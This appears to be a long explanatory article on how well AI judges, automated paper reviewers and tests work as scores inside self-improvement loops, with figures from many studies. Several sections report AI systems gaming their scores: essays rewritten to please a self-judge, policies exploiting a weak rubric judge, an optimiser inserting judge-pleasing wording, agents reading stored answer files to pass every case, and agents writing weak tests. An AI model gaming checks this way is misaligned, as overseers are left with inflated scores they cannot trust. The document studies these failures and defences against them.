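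A useless reviewer can still score well on plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match ICLR's. ICLR rejected 65% of the older papers in the sample, so a rule that always rejects has an accuracy of 65%, the same as the Automated Reviewer. In a trial of different models, GPT-4o reached 68% accuracy but only 54% balanced accuracy, because it rejected nearly everything, including 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted.

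In the next table, a false pass is a paper that the reviewer accepted but the conference rejected, and a false fail is the reverse.

| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 65% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2025 | 66% | 63% | 52% | 17% |
| A second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 73% | 17% | 52% |

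The drop from 69% to 66% could mean that the model remembered some of the older outcomes, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, but it could also be chance, since the margins of error are three to four percentage points. An earlier version of the reviewer, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), used GPT-4o with an example review and rounds of self-criticism. It reached 70% plain accuracy on 500 papers from ICLR 2022.

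The human figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, where the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Lu and colleagues treat one committee's decision as correct and measure how often the other agreed. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that led the project, announced on that basis that the automated reviewer "matches human performance".

The claim holds for balanced accuracy, although, as Lu and colleagues note, the people and the model judged papers from different conferences. But the model wrongly accepted about half of rejected papers, while the human committee wrongly accepted 17%. The model also accepted roughly 66% of the 2025 sample, of which ICLR had accepted 44%.

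Lu and colleagues also report that the model reviewer had a higher F1 score than the human committee, 0.62 to 0.49 on the older papers and 0.67 to 0.49 on the newer ones. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of good papers it accepts. It rises when good papers are more common, as they were in the ICLR samples compared with NeurIPS. A rule that accepted every paper in the 2025 sample would score 0.61, also above the human committee. With its NeurIPS error rates, the human committee would have scored about 0.57 on that sample, which leaves the model with a much smaller lead.

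Conference decisions are a noisy standard. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers the other had accepted. Even a perfect judge of quality would often disagree with such decisions, so 66% may understate how well the model recognises good work. The figure may also overstate this ability, because part of the agreement could come from features that tend to accompany acceptance, such as polished figures. A paper-writing system can add those without doing better research.

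A loop that keeps the better of two candidates depends more on how well the reviewer ranks papers than on whether its accept-or-reject decisions are right. The AUC measures ranking as the probability that the reviewer scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.65 for the 2025 papers, so the reviewer would put about one pair in three in the wrong order. Two drafts of the same paper probably differ less than an accepted and a rejected paper by different authors, so a loop's comparisons should be even harder.

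### What an acceptance is worth

The share of accepted papers that are sound depends on the base rate as well as the reviewer's accuracy, as it does with passing programs. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 (5%) are sound, and a model reviewer is right 69% of the time on both sound and unsound papers.

- It accepts 0.69 × 50, or about 35, of the sound papers.
- It also accepts 0.31 × 950, or about 295, of the unsound ones.

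Of the roughly 330 accepted papers, 35 are sound, or about one in ten. If half of all the graded papers had been sound, 69% of the accepted ones would have been sound.

These inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured whether 5% of machine-written papers are sound, and a conference's acceptance is only a rough sign of soundness. The reviewer also isn't equally accurate on both kinds of paper. With the error rates that Lu and colleagues measured on the older papers, the share of accepted papers that are sound falls to about 9%. With the human committee's error rates, it is 13%, though the committee would also reject half the sound papers.

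One instruction can shift this balance. When Lu and colleagues told the model to reject if unsure, its false-pass rate fell from 45% to 18% and its false-fail rate rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 72% to 73%. In the example above, this stricter prompt would raise the share of sound papers among those accepted from 9% to about 15%. Telling the model to accept if unsure raised the false-pass rate to 88%. These figures come from a smaller trial with wide margins of error, but the shifts in error rates are far larger than the margins.

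### The workshop submissions

Another way to improve the odds is to remove bad papers before the reviewer sees them. Lu and colleagues did this by hand before they submitted work to human referees. They chose three of the 37 manuscripts that the AI Scientist had written for the purpose, based on whether the idea suited the venue, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct. Nobody edited the text of the chosen papers.

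The venue was an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. Its referees knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

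The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the conference's. The result shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often its unfiltered output would be accepted, because people chose which papers to submit.

The experiment is an encouraging check on the Automated Reviewer, but it covered only three papers. The reviewer rated all three below the bar for a conference when given its usual prompt. After the prompt was adjusted to workshop standards, it rated one above the bar, the same one that the human referees preferred.

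The successful paper also had a fault that was not apparent from its text. Lu and colleagues inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which makes the reported accuracy less reliable. The Automated Reviewer reads only the finished manuscript, so it could not have compared the two datasets. Lu and colleagues suggest that experiment logs could enrich its reviews, but they left the logs out so that the model would work from the same material as a human referee.

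### Different models, different grades

A paper's grade can depend heavily on which model gives it. Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and used three model reviewers. Each model received the same prompt and scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews.

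| Model reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human expert who reviewed the same paper suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results.

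The organisers had already refined the prompt on past ICLR papers so that the models' scores would correlate with human ones. But adding two points to every score does not change the correlation, so this tuning could leave a very lenient reviewer lenient. The three models also did not agree closely on which papers were better. The average correlation between pairs of them was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Research Analysis*, sanand0's informal analysis of the public scores, found that the highest and lowest grades were at least three points apart on 49% of papers.

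Because the bar is fixed, these differences affect which papers go forward. A paper with scores of 2, 4 and 6 averages 4.0 and goes forward, but if the lenient reviewer were replaced by a second strict one who also gave a 2, the average would be 2.7. The comparison with human scores covers only the 79 papers with the highest averages. Selecting on high averages favours papers that the models overrated, so the distances between model and human scores might be different for the other 174.

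*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found the same spread in a larger comparison. It compared 12 models' ratings of 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers with the average human ratings, on a ten-point scale. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rated papers 1.50 to 2.43 points higher than people did, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than people did on the two ICLR sets.

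A constant difference of this kind does little harm in a loop that uses one reviewer throughout, because it cancels out when the loop compares two candidates, but differences that vary from paper to paper remain. Li and colleagues found that the models especially overrated weaker submissions, which narrows the gap between the grades of a poor draft and a good one. The error also varied by field, and several models overrated papers on machine-learning systems and causal reasoning by especially large amounts. A loop free to choose its own topics could raise its grades by moving into a field that its reviewer overrates.

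Nearly all the models' reviews also had a smaller share of criticism about clarity than people's reviews did, by as much as 20 percentage points for GPT-5-mini. Several models' reviews had a larger share about reproducibility, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work.

### Useful comments and reliable verdicts

A review contains a verdict and a list of criticisms, and either can be good without the other. For example, two reviewers may both recommend rejecting a paper for different reasons, one of which is mistaken. Most of the favourable recent evidence about model reviewers concerns their criticisms rather than their verdicts.

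Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. An expert in the subfield judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, how significant it was. If it had any significance, the expert also judged whether the review gave enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three judgments, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human reviewer.

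The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. This advantage may come partly from the number of criticisms allowed. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, and a shorter list can leave out weaker points.

Kim and colleagues also compared criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. Pairs of criticisms from two models overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two people. The models came from three different companies. Five runs of a single model, as in the Automated Reviewer, probably overlap even more, so a consensus among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

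*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for model reviewers. King and Worthington used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews. King and Worthington chose a judge from another company because models can favour text written by models.

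Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Three former journal editors, who judged ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington, who had expected a mixed result, found no invented sources in the AI reviews and about a third as many incorrect claims as in the human ones. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

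Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges did not see the original papers, so they may have rewarded the form of a review more than its judgement. This is a fair criticism of the overall ranking, which King and Worthington say the AI judge made from the reviews alone, but they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts in a separate test. Musgrave also complains that nothing in the study separates style from substance, but King and Worthington describe a control for this, in which they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The evidence from human editors is limited, since 87% is only 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten pairs.

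None of this validates an accept-or-reject score. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, and asks them for comprehensive advice to help the author revise. The study therefore compares one set of advice with another. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice led to better papers, as a self-improvement loop would need it to.

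Planted errors allow a more direct test, because the tester knows the right answer. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test model reviewers on finding errors instead of imitating human scores. They used language models to turn 257 conference papers into 1,164 altered versions, each with one contradiction. Review systems found contradictions closer to a paper's main claim more often than those affecting minor details, which is the right priority. However, the planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, because human raters said 34% of a sample did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

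Current models have done far better than people at finding errors planted in medical papers. A preprint described in GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article on a Polish news site, repeated a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial papers containing deliberate flaws. The human reviewers found 27% of the flaws, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. Nobody had asked the human reviewers for a complete list, and many may have stopped at the first flaw serious enough to justify rejection.

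A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted error. To reach a verdict, a reviewer has to decide which objections are true and which are serious enough to justify rejecting the paper. Kim and colleagues found that models were weak at both. Many of the models' incorrect criticisms came from a poor grasp of a subfield's methods or from losing track of long papers and their supplements, and others came from treating minor issues as major ones.

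## Why does a loop find the errors in its own score?

The error rates given so far for tests and model judges mostly describe ordinary candidates. A loop keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and a candidate can score high because it is good or because the test or judge made a mistake in its favour. Selection therefore favours candidates whose scores are too high, even when the score is right on average and no candidate was written to exploit it.

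### Picking the best of 100

Suppose each candidate's score *S* is the sum of its real quality *Q* and an error *E*:

*S* = *Q* + *E*.

*Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is fairly good, since it ranks the better of two random candidates higher 75% of the time.

The loop draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

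1. Variances of independent quantities add, so *S* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The winning score therefore averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55.
3. *Q* and *E* have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of any given score. The winner's real quality averages 1.77.

Selecting with a perfect score would have given an average quality of 2.51. Selecting from 100 candidates with the noisy score works about as well as selecting from 16 with a perfect one.

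| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's real quality | Quality with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The third step is a special case of a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero,

E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

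If the error had three times the variance of the quality, only a quarter of the winning score would be real.

The loop still makes progress here, since real quality rises with every row of the table. But the score overstates that quality by a growing amount, and an independent score of the same winner would average 1.77 instead of 3.55. The inflated score can also block later improvements. If the loop stores 3.55 as the score to beat, it will reject a new candidate with a quality of 2.5 and no scoring error, even though that candidate is better than the current winner.

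### Rare large errors and cheap tricks

More selection always helps in this example because the errors are normal and independent of quality. Very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that a score of 10 probably comes from a quality near 5 and an error near 5. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, the score more likely comes from a single huge error that is unrelated to quality.

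Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both cases for a loop that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the quality's, the average quality of accepted candidates approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted candidates rises without limit.

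The Cauchy distribution is an extreme example. Half of the values from a standard Cauchy distribution lie between −1 and 1, but enormous ones turn up regularly. If the score's errors follow this distribution and quality is normally distributed as before, keeping the higher-scoring of two candidates yields an average quality of 0.24, while keeping the highest-scoring of 100 yields only 0.06.

Real scores may not be this bad. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two reward models, models trained to predict human preferences, were mostly close to normally distributed. A pass rate or a grade from 1 to 10 also has a maximum, which limits the size of any error. The assumption of independence is less safe, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, because a judge's errors usually depend on features of the text.

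A loop can deliberately repeat a scoring error that is tied to a feature by including that feature in new candidates. Suppose the score equals quality, except that a certain phrase adds 3 points, and 2 of the 100 candidates contain it. The best of the other 98 scores 2.50 on average. The better of the two with the phrase has an average quality of only 0.56 but scores 3.56, so it usually wins. If the loop builds its next candidates from this winner, they will probably all contain the phrase. They then all get the same bonus, and the loop goes back to selecting for quality, but from a worse starting point.

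The loop would tend to keep the phrase even if it lowered quality by 1 point while raising the score by 3. An optimiser that reads the judge's comments also doesn't have to find the phrase by chance, because the comments may indicate what the judge rewards.

### The overoptimisation curve

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues measured this effect for reward models and introduced the overoptimisation curve, in which the score keeps rising with optimisation while real quality rises at first and then falls.

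People would have been too expensive as a source of true quality, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. Its preferences supplied the training data for smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score. For best-of-*n* selection, in which the system keeps the highest-scoring of *n* samples, the gold score followed

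*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, unrelated to the test error rates. The variable *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the model's usual ones. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.9 for 100 candidates. The curve rises until *d* = α/(2β), then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

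Independent, normally distributed noise in the score cannot explain the fall in real quality, because quality would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy might learn to give them higher scores. Selection then produces answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem.

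Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The formula fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), again with a large model in place of people. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation cannot raise the attainable gain and risks overoptimisation. For best-of-*n*, *K* is close to log *n* − 1, so the number of candidates worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain itself grows very slowly. Doubling what 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion, because log *M* would have to quadruple.

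Both results concern a score that stays fixed while the candidates change. When a loop trains its own judge or tests, the score changes too and can become less reliable, as in selector drift.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Like repeated reviews by one model, a panel of different judges can't correct the mistakes that its members share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' mistakes overlap by having models choose the better of two responses and comparing the choices with reference labels. They summarise a panel by its effective size,

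*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gives the three an effective size of 1.4 independent judges. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective size above 1.8.

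In the earlier calculation, the candidate chosen from 100 by one judge had a quality of 1.77. Averaging three independent judges would raise that to 2.17. If the same correlations held for numerical grades, three judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 would raise it only to 1.92, while ten with a correlation of 0.21 would raise it to 2.21. A panel can therefore still help when its judges' errors are correlated.

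The figure for the strong judges may be too high because they are wrong on only 8% of examples, so a few wrong reference labels could look like shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting labels barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own.

Language models that write out their verdicts can also share errors with other kinds of judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length.

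The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because judge and model often agreed on the same wrong answer. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models. A loop that uses its own model as the judge could therefore accept the model's usual mistakes and reject a candidate that corrects one, such as a date parser that reads the day first.

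### Does a model prefer its own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. In an influential early study of news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But a judge may also choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because the judge cannot solve the problem and has to guess.

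In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-ran that study and three others with a control for guessing. On questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

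With this control, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods, and about half the results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained, however. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own answers, but the excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. These results cover one model family on one dataset, but they give no reason to expect larger models to be free of the bias.

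Other recent measurements of self-preference disagree. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the candidates and for two judges that gave inflated ratings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The bias remained after controlling for answer order and general leniency, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is not much of a remedy, because revealing them slightly reduced the bias, by about 8%.

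Detailed criteria do not reliably remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on rubrics with objective yes-or-no items, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that the judges still favoured their own outputs. Choosing another model from the same company may not help much. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

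For most self-improvement loops, shared mistakes probably matter more than self-preference. If one model writes every candidate, an equal bonus for its own text cancels out when the loop compares them, but a shared mistake favours the candidates that contain it. Self-preference still matters when the model's text competes with someone else's, or when some candidates are more typical of the model's style than others.

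### Essays that improve only for their judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested a loop in which one model both wrote and judged essays. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the model graded the current essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, then rewrote it under a different prompt. Human readers with a background in the humanities graded the essays using the same rubric, without seeing earlier versions.

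With GPT-3.5, the judge's grades rose well above the readers' grades, which fell in the last round. Both kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. Nobody had told the model to exploit the judge, and the model's weights never changed. GPT-4 also received inflated grades, but the readers' grades rose in the later rounds, so the gap was less serious.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and judge took the same shortcuts because both were the same model. But when a fresh copy of the model graded each essay without the conversation history, its grades stayed close to the readers', so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. The gap between the judge's grades and the readers' was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other.

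This suggests the easy precaution of showing each draft to a judge that has not seen the earlier ones. The evidence for it is limited, because the models are old and 23 starting essays may be too few to detect a real gap. Pan and colleagues studied short personal essays, so the results don't settle what happens when a loop revises a research paper for a model reviewer.

### Training against weak and strong judges

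Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions in medicine and science. Every question came with its own rubric of weighted criteria, and a model judge marked each criterion as met or not met. In their data all the weights are positive, so the reward is

*R* = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

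Separate training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but did not influence training. When the training judge started to mark a criterion as met, Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether the panel agreed. Their "exploitation rate" is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

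| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
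| Change in overall quality without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

In training with the weak judge, its reward rose sharply, while the same reward scored by the panel rose much less and then levelled off. By the end, most of the new credit, given for criteria that had just changed from "not met" to "met", was wrong. The judge's random errors may account for part of the error rate at the start, since many of them will fall among these newly met criteria, but they don't explain why the rate rose during training.

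The weak judge's mistakes were usually simple. Sometimes it gave credit when an answer supplied only one of two things a criterion required. Other times it inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted text that was on the right topic but lacked the specific point. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each type. Training mostly produced more of the errors that the judges already made, rather than new kinds.

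The last two rows of the table show a problem that the strong judge did not solve. They give the change on a seven-point scale when frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the original's without a rubric. In medicine, with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. The trained answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

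Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the other criteria, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so a judge can apply such a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer.

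These results warrant some caution because the verdicts on quality also come from language models, which may share a dislike of long answers, and because each setup had only one training run. The evidence about the rubrics is a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with different rubric weights. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong judge improved until the end, while the one trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after its peak. But HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes, so it could miss the same decline in quality.

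Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide, without a panel, when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training judge's reward didn't reveal that point, because under the weak judge it rose until the end of training or close to it.

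### A field report on prompt optimisation

Wahi ran his prompt-rewriting loops for several months on contract review, compliance checks and code quality. His report is one practitioner's account of ten test suites, with 9 to 100 cases each, and one family of models. Most pass rates come from a single run. The report is useful mainly for its concrete descriptions of how a score can go wrong.

In one working system, an agent had to find faults in contract clauses and explain them, and a model judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with standard wording full of terms that the judge rewarded, like the bonus phrase in the earlier calculation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults.

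Another loop was meant to improve the judge itself. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One proposal replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned text with no ratings, and the program that read its output silently filled in a 3 for everything. Since a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the empty rubric. The mistake was in the rule for handling missing ratings, which nobody had thought of as part of the score.

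Wahi also tried to correct the judge's leniency by hand. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not help, but asking the judge to give reasons before its score helped.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with backend memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
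| 4 | Extra step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user-interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The likely explanation is that reasons can influence a score only when they come before it, but the table is weak evidence for this. The judge's scores exactly matched the existing ratings for 25 of the 54 code directories in round 1 and 28 in round 6. People had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model adjusted to match those people had rated the other 39. The judge could agree more with that model without either getting closer to human opinion.

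### PROCTOR's remedies and their limits

Wahi's main remedy is to stop treating the judge's verdict as final. His system, PROCTOR, divides the work among several components with different powers:

1. A critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the problem, but may not write any prompt text.
2. An optimiser drafts a small edit. It cannot run tests or apply the edit.
3. Fixed rules check the draft. They limit the number of changes and examples, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces output in the required format.
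4. A model judge called the Teacher decides whether the edit is general, clear and workable. It cannot approve anything that the fixed rules have rejected.
5. An orchestrator, the only component with access to tools, applies the edit and runs the training cases again. It keeps the edit only if the pass rate has not fallen.

The format check in step 3 addresses faults like the empty rubric. Two other safeguards address cheating and overfitting. PROCTOR sets aside some cases at the start that the optimiser never sees. It also plants "canary" cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Wahi got the idea for canaries when agents in an early version found stored answer files and passed all 47 cases of a contract suite, including one whose expected answer was nonsense. Without access to the files, the same agent setup passed 68.1%.

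Over about 50 rounds, PROCTOR's safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases caught errors that the Teacher had missed when reading the edit. The total also includes the empty rubric, but elsewhere in the report Wahi credits human review alone with catching it. The count therefore does not measure the automatic rules alone.

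The largest suite gives the best evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 that the optimiser had not seen. Most of the other suites had either four to eight unseen cases or none.

Step 5 is also not fully independent, because for some tasks a model judge decides whether a case passes, and rerunning the cases repeats that judge's errors. The edit that raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% would satisfy the rule in step 5. PROCTOR would stop it only if the fixed rules or the Teacher flagged the standard wording as empty, and Wahi lists no fixed rule that reliably corrects a judge's preference for particular terms.

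The Teacher can become a target in the same way. When the Teacher rejects an edit, the optimiser has up to three attempts to revise it and retains the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that an edit that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only be better suited to the Teacher.

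## How do tests get weaker inside the loop?

An agent that maintains its own tests can raise its score by weakening them, which means making the test suite easier to pass without improving the code. It can do this, intentionally or not, by adding tests that almost any code would pass, copying expected answers from its own faulty code, or changing a test after the code fails it.

Tests can weaken even when the agent isn't trying to cheat, because a loop exposes overly strict tests more readily than lenient ones. Suppose an agent writes one test for the date parser that rejects correct code and another that accepts wrong code. The first test fails, so the agent investigates and perhaps fixes it, but it has no reason to look again at the second, which passes. Over many rounds, lenient tests make up a growing share of the faulty tests left in the suite.

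Weak tests can also inflate a score directly. If the score is the share of tests passed, a parser that passes two of four tests scores 50%. Adding six tests that any parser would pass raises the same parser's score to 80%.

### Weak assertions

An assertion is the part of a test that compares a result with the expected one. It is weak if wrong code satisfies it too.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents write tests for existing open-source software. Each of its 90 test-writing tasks describes in ordinary language which behaviour needs testing, and the agent has to find the relevant code and write the tests. The benchmark then checks that the tests pass on the working code and fail when the relevant code is replaced by a stub that does nothing. A model judge also checks the tests against a rubric written by software engineers.

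One task used paperless-ngx, an open-source program for managing documents. The function under test, handle_mail_rule, processes incoming mail according to a user's rule. GPT-5.4 chose to test it on messages that the program had already seen. In simplified form, the test was:

```python
result = handle_mail_rule(rule)   # the messages were seen before
assert result == 0
assert call_count == 0
assert len(messages) == 2
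```

The working function passes all three assertions, but a function whose entire body is "return 0" also passes them, because code that does nothing leaves two messages in the mailbox too. The reference solution instead used messages that the function had to act on. Marking unread messages as read raised the call count from 0 to 2, and deleting messages reduced the mailbox from three messages to one. The "return 0" function neither marks nor deletes messages, so it fails those tests.

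GPT-5.4's test is correct, and a good suite might well include it, but nothing else in the suite required the function to do any work. When Raghavendra and colleagues examined the top models' failures on the stub check, they repeatedly found this pattern, in which the tests covered a lot of code but had weak assertions. The rubric also showed that agents usually tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what it should leave unchanged.

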